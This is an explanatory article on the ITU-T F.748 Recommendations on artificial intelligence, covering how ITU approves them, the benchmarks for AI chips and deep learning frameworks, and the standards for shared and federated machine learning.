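# The ITU-T F.748 Recommendations on artificial intelligence systems

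## What the F.748 Recommendations on AI are and how they are adopted

The F.748 Recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) are technical standards of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The first, from 2020, describes how to benchmark the chips that run neural networks. Later ones cover joint training on data from several owners, foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), AI agents, and specific tasks such as inspecting transport tunnels with robots. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

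### ITU-T and the standing of its Recommendations

ITU writes standards in its standardization sector, ITU-T. Its members are states, companies, universities and other organisations, with 194 Member States and over 1000 other members according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Companies and other bodies with full rights in the sector are called Sector Members. They can take part in some steps of approval along with states, but other steps are open only to states.

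Every four years the members meet as the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets up study groups and gives each one a list of Questions. Resolution 1, the sector's rules of procedure, defines a Question as an area of work that normally leads to one or more Recommendations (ITU, 2022). (The 2022 text remained in force after the assembly of October 2024, according to ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2025).) At least four members must normally commit to supporting the work on a new Question, for example by sending in contributions, supplying editors or hosting meetings. A Recommendation is "an answer to a Question or part of a Question". The answer can be general guidance, a preferred method for some task, or a procedure for a specific application, so a test method for AI software can count as a telecommunication standard.

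ITU says its Recommendations have "non-mandatory status until they are adopted in national laws". It maintains that users generally comply anyway because the texts are of high quality and because the interconnection of networks depends on them. The second reason is strong for a signalling protocol, since an operator who departs from it may be unable to connect calls. It applies much less to most of the AI texts, because a chip maker can measure its product in some other way without losing any network connection.

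### Why AI sits among multimedia services

The F series is titled "Non-telephone telecommunication services". The index in ITU's *Non-telephone telecommunication services* lists the international telegram first, then telex and fax, with multimedia services starting at F.700.

The F.748 Recommendations numbered below .11 cover an older subject. F.748.0 and F.748.1 are about the Internet of things (everyday devices with a network connection), and F.748.2 and F.748.3 are about "machine socialization" (relations among such machines). F.748.5 describes a service layer for communication between machines, and F.748.6 describes a multimedia communication system for Internet of things devices. The index has no entry for .4 or for .7 to .10. The AI texts start at F.748.11, and as of 31 August 2026 there were 80 titles from there to F.748.93. A few are only loosely about AI, such as one on digital twin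 platforms. ITU-T also has AI texts under other numbers, such as F.781.2 on machine-learning software used as a medical device.

The placement reflects the committee's history more than the content of the texts. When ITU-T created Study Group 16 (SG16) in 1996, the group took over earlier studies on multimedia services, and it later began the AI texts. Its successor's mandate still covers AI as a technology "to enhance multimedia applications and services", according to ITU (2025). Under Resolution 1, a study group may seek approval only for texts within its mandate, as its Questions define it. An AI standard from this group therefore has to be framed as a multimedia standard, whatever its subject. Some titles seem to be worded with this rule in mind. F.748.45, for example, is about AI-based code generation "in multimedia applications".

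### From Study Group 16 to Study Group 21

SG16 no longer exists. In January 2024 ITU-T's advisory group started a merger of SG16 with Study Group 9, which dealt with broadband cable and television. The assembly approved the merger that October, creating Study Group 21 (SG21) for the 2025-2028 study period. SG21 first met in Geneva in January 2025, with 499 participants from 39 countries. At first, the organisers simply joined the two communities together to preserve their work.

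The AI work stayed in a Question numbered 5 (Q5), now titled "Artificial intelligence-enabled multimedia applications". According to ITU, Q5's work includes methods for evaluating AI models, datasets and services. Other Questions in SG21 cover AI for accessibility, health and digital culture.

F.748.11, F.748.12, F.748.13 and F.748.24 all went through SG16. SG21 made its first decisions on the series at its January 2025 meeting, where it passed F.748.42, .44, .45, .46, .50 and .51 on for approval (ITU, *Executive summary*, 2025). The numbering does not reliably follow date order. SG21 approved F.748.39 only in July 2026, long after it had dealt with many higher-numbered texts (ITU, 2026).

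### From proposal to finished draft

A Recommendation starts as a proposal that the study group accepts as a work item under a provisional name. F.748.11, for example, was first called F.AI-DLPB. ITU's public work programme lists each item's title, the Question it belongs to, the intended approval route and the supporting members. An editor then prepares successive drafts.

People outside ITU-T normally cannot follow this stage because access to working documents comes with membership. For example, ITU's public page *Trusted contribution evaluation framework on federated machine learning services* (2023) shows only the title, date and file size of a July 2023 draft of F.748.24. Opening the file requires an ITU account with member access.

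SG21 drops some work items before completing them. At its July 2026 meeting, it opened 63 new work items and dropped eight, five of them from Q5, including one on optical character recognition.

When the group judges a draft mature, it can give Consent, which starts the Alternative Approval Process (AAP), or make a Determination, which starts the Traditional Approval Process (TAP). AAP is faster, while TAP includes a formal consultation of the Member States. Under Resolution 1, TAP is for texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs and numbering plans, and for texts whose scope is in doubt. All other texts go through AAP by default, including most of the AI series. In July 2026, SG21 gave Consent to ten F.748 texts and determined two. Recommendations have the same status whichever process is used.

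### The Alternative Approval Process

Recommendation A.8 contains the rules for AAP. ITU (2024) lists the January 2024 edition as in force. The draft of that edition, in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), did not change the process itself.

After Consent, the Director of ITU-T's secretariat announces a four-week "last call" and makes the edited text available with a summary. During those weeks, any Member State or Sector Member may object, and should give reasons and suggest helpful changes. If no comments arrive, or only comments about typing errors, the text becomes a Recommendation at the end of the four weeks without a further meeting or vote.

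A substantive comment stops this. The study group's chair, in consultation with the secretariat, can hold the text for the next study group meeting if one is close, or ask the experts to resolve the comments first. After comment resolution, the text can go to an additional three-week review, again open to states and Sector Members. If substantive comments come in again, the study group has to settle the matter at a meeting.

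Members at that meeting first try to reach a decision that nobody opposes, and a company's opposition counts as much as a state's. If they fail, the text still passes unless two or more of the Member States present oppose it after consulting their Sector Members in the room. A company can therefore delay a text and force a debate, but it cannot block the text without help from governments. A member with milder doubts can have ITU append a short note of concern to the Recommendation. If the text fails, the group may authorise more work on it, or the chair may start another last call without a new Consent.

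A single state can also declare at the meeting that the text has policy or regulatory implications, or that there is doubt about whether it does. The text then moves to TAP or back to a new last call. Under TAP, as explained below, one state's opposition is enough to block approval.

The first three AI texts were approved under the 2008 edition of A.8, so none of these procedures applied to them. F.748.11 received SG16's Consent on 3 July 2020 and was approved on 13 August, 41 days later, according to ITU's *Metrics and evaluation methods for deep neural network processor benchmark* (2020). F.748.12, on evaluating deep learning frameworks (the software in which developers build and train neural networks), received Consent on 30 April 2021 and was approved on 13 June, 44 days later, according to ITU's *Deep learning software framework evaluation methodology* (2021). ITU's *Technical framework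 for shared machine learning system* (2021) gives the same two dates for F.748.13, on joint learning from several parties' data.

F.748.11 has the status code "AT" and the other two have "A". In ITU's *About AAP*, "A" means approved as seen during the last call, and "AT" means approved with corrections of typing errors. A text that drew more substantial comments before approval gets "AC", so it seems that no member pressed a substantive objection to any of the three. The dates are consistent with this, because a last call and an additional review would together take 49 days, longer than any of these texts took. The 13 to 16 days beyond the four-week last call were probably spent on final editing and waiting for the announcement, since the last call starts at the announcement, not at Consent.

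The lack of objections is hard to interpret. It could reflect broad agreement, or it could mean that few members outside the drafting group read the texts closely, and the codes are the same in both cases.

### The Traditional Approval Process

F.748.24 went through the slower approval route. It provides a framework for evaluating each party's contribution to federated machine learning, in which parties keep their own data and exchange model parameters or updates.

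ITU listed the item under AAP in its work programme for 2017-2020 and under TAP in the entry for the following period. Resolution 1 allows such a switch. A member submits a written request with reasons, and another member seconds it. The states and Sector Members at the meeting then decide by consensus, or the states vote if there is no consensus. The route cannot change after Determination. Russia made a request of this kind in Study Group 13 in 2026, over a draft on quantum key distribution, according to ITU's *Last meeting results on Recommendations, Supplements and technical reports* (2026).

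The two entries for F.748.24 show the change of route but not the reason for it. The item's summary mentions data security, privacy and legal compliance, which a government could well see as having regulatory implications. But the subject of federated learning does not by itself determine the route, because SG21 sent F.748.84, also on federated machine learning, through AAP in July 2026.

Once a study group or working party has determined a text, the Director announces that the study group will consider it for approval at a coming meeting. Members must receive this notice at least three months before the meeting, and the text must be available in the official languages at least one month before. Meanwhile, the Director asks the Member States whether the study group may consider the text for approval, and only they may answer. If at least 70 per cent of the replies are in favour, or if no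 state replies, the text goes to the meeting. Otherwise it has to wait, and the study group should consider the reasons and changes that the objecting states have put forward.

At the meeting, the states' delegations must approve the text unopposed, so one objection stops it. A delegation can also abstain, attach a reservation to the text, or ask for up to four more weeks to consider its position. If its government formally objects within that time, the text goes back to the study group. States use these powers. ITU reports that in July 2026 Study Group 11 did not approve its draft Q.5057 after a consultation under TAP.

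The draft of F.748.24 for Determination is dated 20 July 2023, and the text was approved on 15 April 2024, about 270 days later. That is more than six times as long as any of the first three texts took. Much of the difference arises because AAP can finish by correspondence, whereas TAP always needs a second meeting, and study groups meet rarely. SG21 determined F.748.83 and F.748.92 in July 2026, and the schedule in its chair's 2025 report puts the next full meeting in July 2027. If that schedule holds, the two texts will wait a year.

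### Publication, and what approval does not involve

After approval, the Director notifies the members and ITU publishes the text. Participants in the work should have declared any patents they know of that a user might need, but ITU takes no position on whether such claims are valid. As a guideline, members should not normally seek to amend a new text for at least two years, unless the amendment adds to what they agreed or corrects a significant error.

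The conditions for approval all concern the document. It must be mature, within the group's mandate, properly edited and accompanied by a summary, and members must have had a chance to object. Neither Resolution 1 nor A.8 requires a laboratory to try out a proposed benchmark, anyone to build a system to the specification, or a product to pass a test. If a draft includes software or test data, the secretariat must receive them with the text, but approval does not depend on anyone running them. ITU could therefore approve F.748.11, a method for benchmarking chips, without benchmarking a chip. Approval of an F.748 Recommendation is not evidence that ITU has checked a product advertised as following it.

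## Benchmarks for AI chips and deep learning frameworks

F.748.11 describes a method for comparing chips that run deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI. The 18-page ITU document covers both training (fitting a model to data) and inference (running the fitted model on new inputs). Chip buyers could use the method to choose between products, and chip makers could use it to support claims about speed.

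### The four layers under test

A chip's speed depends heavily on the software that runs on it, so ITU's *Metrics and evaluation methods for a deep neural network processor benchmark* (F.748.11, 2020) covers both. It divides the system into four layers: workload, AI framework, hardware acceleration SDK (software development kit) and processor hardware.

The workload is the job the chip has to do, and consists of a task, a model and test data. An example is classifying photographs with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The AI framework is a deep learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Below it, the acceleration SDK converts the model's operations into a form that suits the chip. Chip makers often supply this layer, as NVIDIA does with TensorRT. The processor can be anything from a graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre to a neural processor in a phone.

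The two middle layers can make a large difference. NVIDIA reported that its software updates between March and June 2020 made fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large 2.1 times as fast on the same server. Software can also change a model's answers. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an object-detection model whose accuracy score fell from 23.1 to 22.3 per cent when developers converted it from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, the version for mobile devices. The mobile version used a different routine for one step of the detection. A test result therefore applies to a chip together with its software, and a buyer who runs other software may get quite different results.

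The Recommendation has three main principles for testing. Tests should resemble real use (practicality), competing chips should face the same conditions (fairness), and another laboratory should be able to repeat a test and get about the same result (reproducibility).

Fairness is probably the hardest to achieve. Code that is identical for every vendor may happen to suit one vendor's chip, but if vendors may rewrite it, the test partly measures the skill of their programmers. MLPerf, a widely used set of AI benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, lets vendors rewrite the code but limits what they can change. In its closed division they must keep the same model, while the open division allows a different one, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. F.748.11 has clauses on reference implementations for training and inference, which give vendors a common starting point.

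### What the metrics mean

F.748.11 has two metrics for training, time and accuracy, and neither is very useful alone. A chip can process the training data quickly by using low-precision arithmetic and still produce a poor model. The usual solution is to set an accuracy target and measure how long the system takes to reach it.

The six metrics for inference are latency, throughput, power consumption, energy efficiency, accelerator utilization and accuracy. Latency is the delay between an input and its result, and throughput is the number of inputs the system handles per second. Power consumption is the electrical power the system draws, in watts. *The evaluation of Artificial Intelligent chips* (Zhang, 2022), a set of slides from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, defines energy efficiency as throughput divided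 by power. Accelerator utilization is how much of the chip's capacity the workload uses. Testers often calculate it by dividing the operations per second the chip achieves by its theoretical maximum.

These metrics can rank the same chips in different orders. In the invented figures below, two chips classify the same photographs with the same model and equal accuracy.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
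| Throughput (images per second) | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 150 |
| Energy efficiency (images per second per watt) | 5 | 8 |
| Images processed at once | 64 | 6 |
| Latency (milliseconds) | 32 | 5 |

Chip A has two-thirds more throughput than Chip B, but B classifies 60 per cent more images with the same energy. To classify 100 million photographs, A would take about 14 hours and use 5.6 kilowatt-hours, while B would take about 23 hours and use 3.5 kilowatt-hours. B also has lower latency, because A reaches its high throughput only by processing images in large batches. A company sorting an archive overnight might choose A, but B would be better for a camera in a car.

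The energy ranking also depends on which parts of the machine the tester counts. If each chip sits in a server whose other parts draw 300 watts, Chip A processes 2.9 images per second per watt and Chip B processes 2.7, so A becomes the more efficient. A power figure therefore means little unless the tester states which parts it covers.

In practice, accuracy would rarely be equal either. Vendors can often gain speed by lowering accuracy, for instance by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. Reddi and colleagues think it prudent to give up one per cent of accuracy to halve the cost when identifying cat photos, but less so when detecting pedestrians.

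### The tasks, and where the targets came from

One of Zhang's slides lists the F.748.11 tasks. Half have a numerical target for training, and the others have only a metric, such as top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first guess is right). The table below compares the tasks with those in MLPerf Training v0.7, the 2020 round, using the targets that NVIDIA and MLCommons list.

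| Task and model | Data set in the CAICT slides | Target in the CAICT slides | MLPerf Training v0.7 | Last MLPerf Training version with this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Top-1 or top-5 accuracy, no figure | 75.90% | v4.1 |
| Object detection, SSD | VOC2012 | mAP or mIoU, no figure | 23.0% mAP, on the COCO data set | v1.1 |
| Object detection, YOLO v3 | COCO | mAP or mIoU, no figure | Not included | None |
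| Semantic segmentation, DeepLab v3+ | VOC2012 | mIoU, no figure | Not included | None |
| Language, BERT | Wikipedia | 0.712 masked-word accuracy | Included; target 0.72 by v5.0 | v5.0 |
| Translation, GNMT | WMT16 English-German | 24.0 SacreBLEU | 24.0 SacreBLEU | v0.7 |
| Translation, Transformer | WMT16 English-German | 25.0 BLEU | 25.0 BLEU | v0.7 |
| Recommendation, DLRM | 1TB Click Logs | 0.8025 AUC | 0.8025 AUC | v2.1 |

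Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a model finds and labels objects, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the overlap between the regions it marks and the true ones. Masked-word accuracy is the share of hidden words the model fills in correctly. BLEU and SacreBLEU compare a translation with human translations. For the recommendation model, AUC is the chance that it ranks an item a user clicked above one the user ignored, so 0.8025 means it ranks about four in five such pairs correctly.

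Three of the four numerical targets are identical to MLPerf's, including 0.8025, a figure two groups are unlikely to have chosen independently. CAICT most likely took the figures from MLPerf. The recommendation test was new in MLPerf v0.7, and MLCommons developed it with its advisory board of academics and industry researchers. Such borrowing is sensible because a chip maker can reuse its preparation for one benchmark in the other.

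The image tasks are a bigger problem because they have no agreed accuracy at which to stop training. A tester who stops training ResNet-50 at 74 per cent accuracy will report a shorter time than one who waits for 76, so testers would have to agree on a target before comparing training times.

MLPerf also tries to reduce the effect of random variation, which can be large because training starts from random values. Testers run each benchmark several times, discard the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that the averages still vary by roughly 2.5 per cent either way for image tests and 5 per cent for others, so a 3 per cent lead on BERT could be due to chance.

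### What MLPerf tests now

None of the eight models in the CAICT table is still in MLPerf Training. MLPerf dropped the two translation tests after v0.7, so they were already being phased out when ITU approved F.748.11.

By November 2025, most of the suite's tests used generative AI models. NVIDIA lists three tests with Llama language models and one with the image generator FLUX.1. The other three used a newer recommendation model, a graph neural network, and an object detector.

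In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) added DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, two "mixture of experts" language models, in which a router sends each token (a small piece of text) to a few specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to NVIDIA (2026), the November 2026 round also has a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

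The inference tests have changed in the same direction. Results that NVIDIA retrieved in April 2026 cover two language models, a model that handles images and text, a video generator and a recommendation model. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) shows that Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, was still in use in September. In November, NVIDIA made its first submission to a newer suite, MLPerf Endpoints. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports those results as throughput per watt, the ratio CAICT uses for energy efficiency.

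The 2020 edition of F.748.11 is still in force. Its metrics do not depend on the choice of model, so a tester could apply them to DeepSeek-V3. However, results on older models do not reliably show how a chip will handle current ones. ResNet-50 fits easily on one chip, while a system that runs a mixture-of-experts model must hold hundreds of billions of parameters in memory and often move data between many chips. A tester who switches to a new model also can't compare results with testers who still use the old one, unless an organisation coordinates the change, as MLCommons does for MLPerf.

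### CAICT and the AIIA benchmark

According to ITU, Weimin Zhang and Zheyu Zhang edited F.748.11. Both worked at CAICT, according to the author list of a 2021 paper they wrote with colleagues. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) made the request to ITU. Its *Proposal for a new work item* is dated 19 September 2019.

By then CAICT had a benchmark to build on. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), founded in October 2017, had 728 members by January 2022, according to Zhang's slides. Its AIIA DNN (deep neural network) benchmark began with chips for phones and other small devices. The alliance released a test standard for these chips in October 2018 and the first results in March 2019, six months before the ministry wrote to ITU. A second round for small devices followed in June, and results for cloud inference in November.

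In the 2021 paper, partly supported by the AIIA project, Zhang and colleagues ran ten models on six cloud, desktop and mobile devices with chips from Qualcomm, HiSilicon and NVIDIA. The models had been trained in three frameworks. The paper concluded that a benchmark should vary the training framework, inference software, input size and numerical precision as well as the task. This supports treating software as part of the system under test, as F.748.11 does.

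Participation in the AIIA benchmark was modest. Seven companies, including Huawei's HiSilicon, Baidu and Horizon, took part in 2020, with ten chip tests between them. Four companies took part in 2021, with six tests. There appears to be no public record of a later round. The alliance also helped to fill a catalogue of AI chips for buyers, but few of the chips listed had gone through the AIIA benchmark, only six of 46 in one edition and two of 44 in another. For comparison, MLCommons had nine submitting organisations and 138 results in its 2020 training round, and 24 organisations in June 2026.

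These AIIA benchmark rounds do not show that anyone used F.748.11. The earliest predates the Recommendation, and the alliance has its own standards for small devices, cloud inference and cloud training. China also has a separate industry standard for benchmarking AI chips. Zhang presents F.748.11 alongside these standards as another product of the same project, and does not describe any test as an F.748.11 test.

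### Evaluating deep learning frameworks

F.748.12 covers deep learning frameworks, the software layer above the chip. ITU says it is meant to help manufacturers benefit from the strengths of particular frameworks and avoid their weaknesses. ITU lists 22 criteria for training frameworks and ten for inference frameworks. These criteria are much broader than the chip metrics because a team may have to use the framework it picks for years.

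The training criteria start with what the text calls "ecological construction", which covers the framework's interface, the number and activity of its developers, and how they handle problems that users report. An evaluator can count contributors and measure how long reports stay open. But a framework with one corporate sponsor and few outside contributors may be better maintained than a busy volunteer project, and developers can close a report without fixing the problem.

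Ease of use is the largest group, with nine criteria, and relies most on judgement. An evaluator can check whether a framework runs on several platforms or includes a library of ready-made models. They can also check whether it supports dynamic graphs, which it builds as the program runs, and static graphs, which it builds beforehand. But an experienced engineer and a student could reasonably give opposite answers about how good the tutorials are or how hard it is to find a bug.

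The performance criteria are easier to measure. They cover the speed of the framework's own models, the speed of models that users write, and support for hardware acceleration. Testing both kinds of model is useful because developers may have carefully tuned the built-in ones. Most of the criteria for supported hardware and systems need little more than a yes or no answer on whether the framework runs on ordinary processors, on one or several GPUs, across many machines, and on different operating systems. A framework that meets these criteria may still run badly on a chip it supports.

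The last group, "security and stability", covers data security and the use of third-party libraries. Despite the group's name, stability itself is a criterion under ease of use. An evaluator can list the libraries and look up their known flaws, but has to judge how serious the remaining risk is.

The criteria for inference frameworks rely more on measurement. Four concern performance: inference speed, start-up speed, use of system resources such as memory, and energy consumption. Start-up speed matters on a phone, where an app may load a model, use it once and close. Other criteria cover tools for optimising a model, support for different hardware, and a common format for moving models between frameworks. The only security criterion is encryption of the model, which can stop someone from copying it off a device. It is easy to check that a model is encrypted, but testing how well the encryption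 resists attack takes a specialist. None of the inference criteria is named for accuracy, so a framework that speeds up a model by making it slightly less accurate could look better than it should.

F.748.12 has no clause on pass marks, weights or an overall score, so users apparently have to combine the results themselves. The weights they choose can change which framework comes first. Suppose one framework scores 9 out of 10 for performance and 5 for ease of use, while another scores 6 and 8. The first wins by 7.4 to 6.8 if performance counts for 60 per cent of the total, but loses by 7.2 to 6.6 if it counts for 40 per cent. Leaving the weights open is reasonable, because a phone maker and a university have different needs, but readers can't learn much from a claim that a framework "did well under F.748.12" without knowing the weights.

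It is less clear who drafted F.748.12 than who drafted F.748.11. The work programme lists no supporting members for either text. ITU registered the two work items 22 minutes apart on 3 October 2019, which suggests that they came in the same batch of proposals, but this is not enough to attribute F.748.12 to CAICT.

### From chips to clusters and cloud platforms

Large models need many chips working together. Multiplying one chip's speed by the number of chips does not reliably predict the cluster's speed, because the chips spend part of their time exchanging data and waiting for each other. In the June 2026 MLPerf round, NVIDIA trained the DeepSeek-V3 test model in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. In November, it needed 8.03 minutes with 1,024 GPUs of the same type. Eight times as many chips gave only about four times the speed, although software changes between the rounds make the comparison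 rough.

F.748.18 (2022) extends benchmarking to clusters. It provides metrics, test methods and a guideline for technical testing, according to ITU's *Metric and evaluation methods for AI-enabled multimedia application computing power benchmark* (2022). It is meant to measure computing power on real applications, which is more informative than adding up the theoretical maximum of every chip. ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* says the Recommendation also gives guidance on configuring test parameters automatically. This could matter a good deal for a cluster, where poor settings can leave expensive chips idle.

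F.748.26 (2024) covers cloud platforms, where customers rent computing power and software to develop and run models. Its main addition is a division into three levels, set out in ITU's *Technical specification for artificial intelligence cloud platforms* (2024). The operation level tests calculation, network traffic, and reading and writing data separately. The model level covers training, algorithm development, inference and deployment (putting a finished model into service). The platform level covers the performance of the whole service.

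The levels can help engineers find the cause of a problem. If a platform trains a model slowly but its chips calculate quickly in the operation tests, the engineers should check the network or storage next, which they would not know from a single training time.

F.748.26 also covers documentation in more detail, with clauses on the configuration of the cluster, each machine in it, the software and the physical environment, and requirements for a benchmark report and supporting materials. These details matter because a cloud provider can change the machines behind a service without changing the service's name, so a customer who repeats a test six months later may be testing different hardware.

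SG21 has since begun to study the link between chips and the energy use of large models. According to ITU, a 2025 technical report on foundation models proposes measuring throughput per watt for both training and inference. F.748.11 includes energy efficiency only among its inference metrics, although a large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks.

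## Shared and federated machine learning

An organisation may lack the data to train a good model, and other organisations that hold the missing records may be unable to hand them over because of privacy law or because the records would help a competitor. F.748.13 provides a framework for "shared machine learning", in which several parties train a model on their combined data while technical protection keeps each party's records hidden from the others.

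The appendix to ITU's *Technical framework for a shared machine learning system* (2021) has three use cases: recognising telecom fraud with data from multiple networks, managing credit risk, and marketing. As a hypothetical example of the first, suppose a foreign number calls 30 customers of Network A, 50 of Network B and 40 of Network C in one morning. A total of 120 calls to strangers would look unusual, but each network's count might not. To see the total, the networks would have to combine their call records, which reveal whom their customers talk to.

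ITU's *Management requirements for federated machine learning systems* (2024) states that merging user data from various sources to build a model is illegal under current regulations. This is too sweeping, since European law, for example, allows it with a legal basis such as consent. Technical protection does not provide that basis, so a network operator still needs one to train a model on call records it never discloses.

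### Roles and security requirements

F.748.13 defines four roles. The data provider supplies data, the computation platform runs the training, the task initiator starts a job, and the result receiver gets the output. In the fraud case, the three networks would be data providers, and one of them might also start the task. Because the roles are separate, a regulator could initiate a task without seeing any call records, or a bank could receive the finished fraud model without contributing data.

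The functional requirements cover the management of data, algorithms and computations. The security requirements have five headings, and each answers a different worry in the fraud case:

- Authentication: the platform has to know that a file really comes from Network B.
- Access control: Network B may upload its own records but not open Network C's.
- Security auditing: a log lets the networks find out later who ran which job on which data.
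- Data security: encryption can stop outsiders from reading or altering the records in storage or on the way.
- Privacy protection: people with legitimate access should not learn more than they need about individual customers.

A system can do well on data security and still fail on privacy. For example, a platform can encrypt a model and deliver it safely to the right receiver, but the receiver might still be able to work out from the model that a certain customer's calls were in the training data.

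### The centralized mode

In the centralized mode, all the data goes to one platform. An aggregation service of this kind may itself be untrustworthy, as ITU (2023) notes in a technical report on data sharing. One remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor, often called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. AntTech's *Shared Machine Learning*, from the technology channel of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, describes a system built on Intel's version, SGX. With such a system, the fraud case could run like this:

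1. The platform starts an enclave and loads the training program into it.
2. The chip signs a statement of which program is inside. The networks check the signature and compare the program with the one they agreed on. This step is called remote attestation.
3. Each network encrypts its call records, uploads them, and passes the key to the enclave over a protected channel.
4. The enclave decrypts the records, matches them by calling number, and finds the 120 calls. It trains the model on these combined records.
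5. The enclave sends the model to the result receiver and erases the records.

The networks still have to trust the chip maker, even though they do not have to trust the platform's staff with their data. In 2018, for example, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to read secrets from SGX enclaves, including attestation keys. The networks also need someone competent to read the program, because attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless. A carelessly written program could include call records in its output.

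SGX also originally limited enclaves to 128 MB of memory, far too little for a large set of call records, so Ant adapted its algorithms and spread the work over several machines. Later Intel server chips raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes. The models AntTech lists for the system, such as logistic regression and boosted decision trees, are small by current standards but suit fraud detection well.

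### The decentralized mode

In the decentralized mode, the parties compute together without giving any one of them the readable data. AntTech bases this mode on secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result from private inputs. Neither TEEs nor MPC appears in the headings of F.748.13, so the pairing of each mode with one technique comes from Ant's design. Other pairings are possible, such as a central server that computes on encrypted data without an enclave.

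Secret sharing is the easiest MPC method to follow. Each network splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to the count, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other two networks. All sums in the table ignore the thousands, so 1,030 counts as 30.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A's count (30) | 412 | 87 | 531 |
| Network B's count (50) | 205 | 690 | 155 |
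| Network C's count (40) | 777 | 118 | 145 |
| Sum of the shares | 394 | 895 | 831 |

Each network adds up the shares it holds. The three sums add up to 2,120, and dropping the thousands leaves 120, the correct total. Network A has received only 205 and 777 from the others, and neither number contains any information about their counts of 50 and 40.

Training a model takes many such steps. First the networks need to find the calling numbers that occur in more than one set of records, for which AntTech lists a "secure intersection" operation. They then combine the counts as above, but keep the total in shares. They multiply it by the model's current weights, turn the result into a fraud probability, compare that with known cases, and adjust the weights. After many rounds, the result receiver collects the shares of the final weights and adds them up. Additions are fast because each network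 can do them alone, but multiplications usually require the networks to exchange messages, which makes MPC training much slower than ordinary training.

AntTech says the data never leaves its owner's domain, yet its workflow includes uploading encrypted data to cloud storage. The claim is true only if "data" means readable data. A network operator whose licence or national law forbids exporting call records in any form would need to check whether the upload complies.

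The networks now have to trust each other instead of a chip maker. A and B together hold two of the three shares of C's count, but they can't learn anything about the count from those shares alone. If the networks publish the total of 120, however, A and B can subtract their own counts and get C's exact count of 40. Many MPC protocols also assume that everyone follows the rules, and protocols that withstand cheating take longer to run.

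In either mode, a network can submit false records, which are harder to spot when the data is hidden. The finished model may also reveal something about the people in the training data, particularly if the receiver can query it without limit. Differential privacy, which AntTech includes among its techniques, reduces this risk by adding random noise, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. AntTech describes many of the techniques as immature.

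### IEEE 2830 and the origins of F.748.13

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a standard on the same idea, IEEE 2830-2021. TMTPOST (2022), a Chinese business news site, reports that Ant Group chaired the working group and spent two years on the text with Peking University, Zhejiang University and other partners. GlobalSpec's *Technical Framework and Requirements of Trusted Execution Environment based Shared Machine Learning* (2021) dates the standard to 16 June 2021, three days after ITU approved F.748.13.

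The IEEE standard, *Technical Framework and Requirements of Trusted Execution Environment based Shared Machine Learning* (2021), is narrower. Its method requires a third party's TEE, so it corresponds only to the centralized mode of F.748.13. It also specifies protocols. A product that trains models by MPC could fit the decentralized mode of F.748.13 but would not be shared machine learning in IEEE's sense, so buyers need to know which standard a seller means by the term.

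ITU's documents do not establish that Ant also led the ITU text. They name the editors as Xiongwei Jia, Kepeng Li, Zhenting Li and Yang Pan, but do not give their employers or list any supporting members. ITU's records of contributions show that China Unicom, a telephone operator, proposed a new use case in September 2019 (ITU, *F.AI-MLTF*, 2019). Alibaba China submitted updates alone in June 2020 (ITU, *F.AI-MLTF*, 2020) and jointly with China Unicom in April 2021 (ITU, *F.AI-MLTF*, 2021). The editors probably came from these two companies, though the records do not link any of the four to either one.

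Ant's ideas may still have shaped the text, since Ant was Alibaba's financial affiliate. AntTech's *Interpretation of the Shared Intelligence Standard and Its Practical Applications* describes a Chinese alliance standard that includes both TEEs and MPC and uses risk control and marketing as example scenarios. F.748.13 has the same two use cases and a third, telecom fraud, which may well be the one China Unicom proposed. AntTech also reports that Ant and Jiangsu Bank used a TEE to build a joint credit-risk model. This is evidence that the approach works in practice, but not that anyone has applied the ITU text.

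### Federated learning and the value of a contribution

The later Recommendations mostly concern federated machine learning. Usually, a coordinator sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains it on local data and returns the changed parameters, and the coordinator averages them, giving more weight to participants with more data. If Network A has 3 million examples and gets 0.2 for some parameter, while Network B has 1 million and gets 0.6, the new value is 0.3. The coordinator then sends out the averaged model, and the cycle repeats.

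This is simpler and faster than MPC, but it would not solve the fraud case above. Each network would train on its own count of 30, 50 or 40, and none would see the combined count of 120. The networks would gain a useful model trained on more examples of fraud, but they would not have joined their records about the same caller. A variant called vertical federated learning does join such records, using extra cryptography. The updates can also leak information. An attacker who sees them can sometimes reconstruct training examples, so keeping the data local protects it less than it might seem to.

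F.748.24 addresses incentives for participants, who contribute unequally. ITU considers a trusted way of measuring contributions essential to attracting more participants. The framework has components for collecting data, calculating contributions, managing models and tasks, and connecting to a distributed ledger, which is a record shared across many computers.

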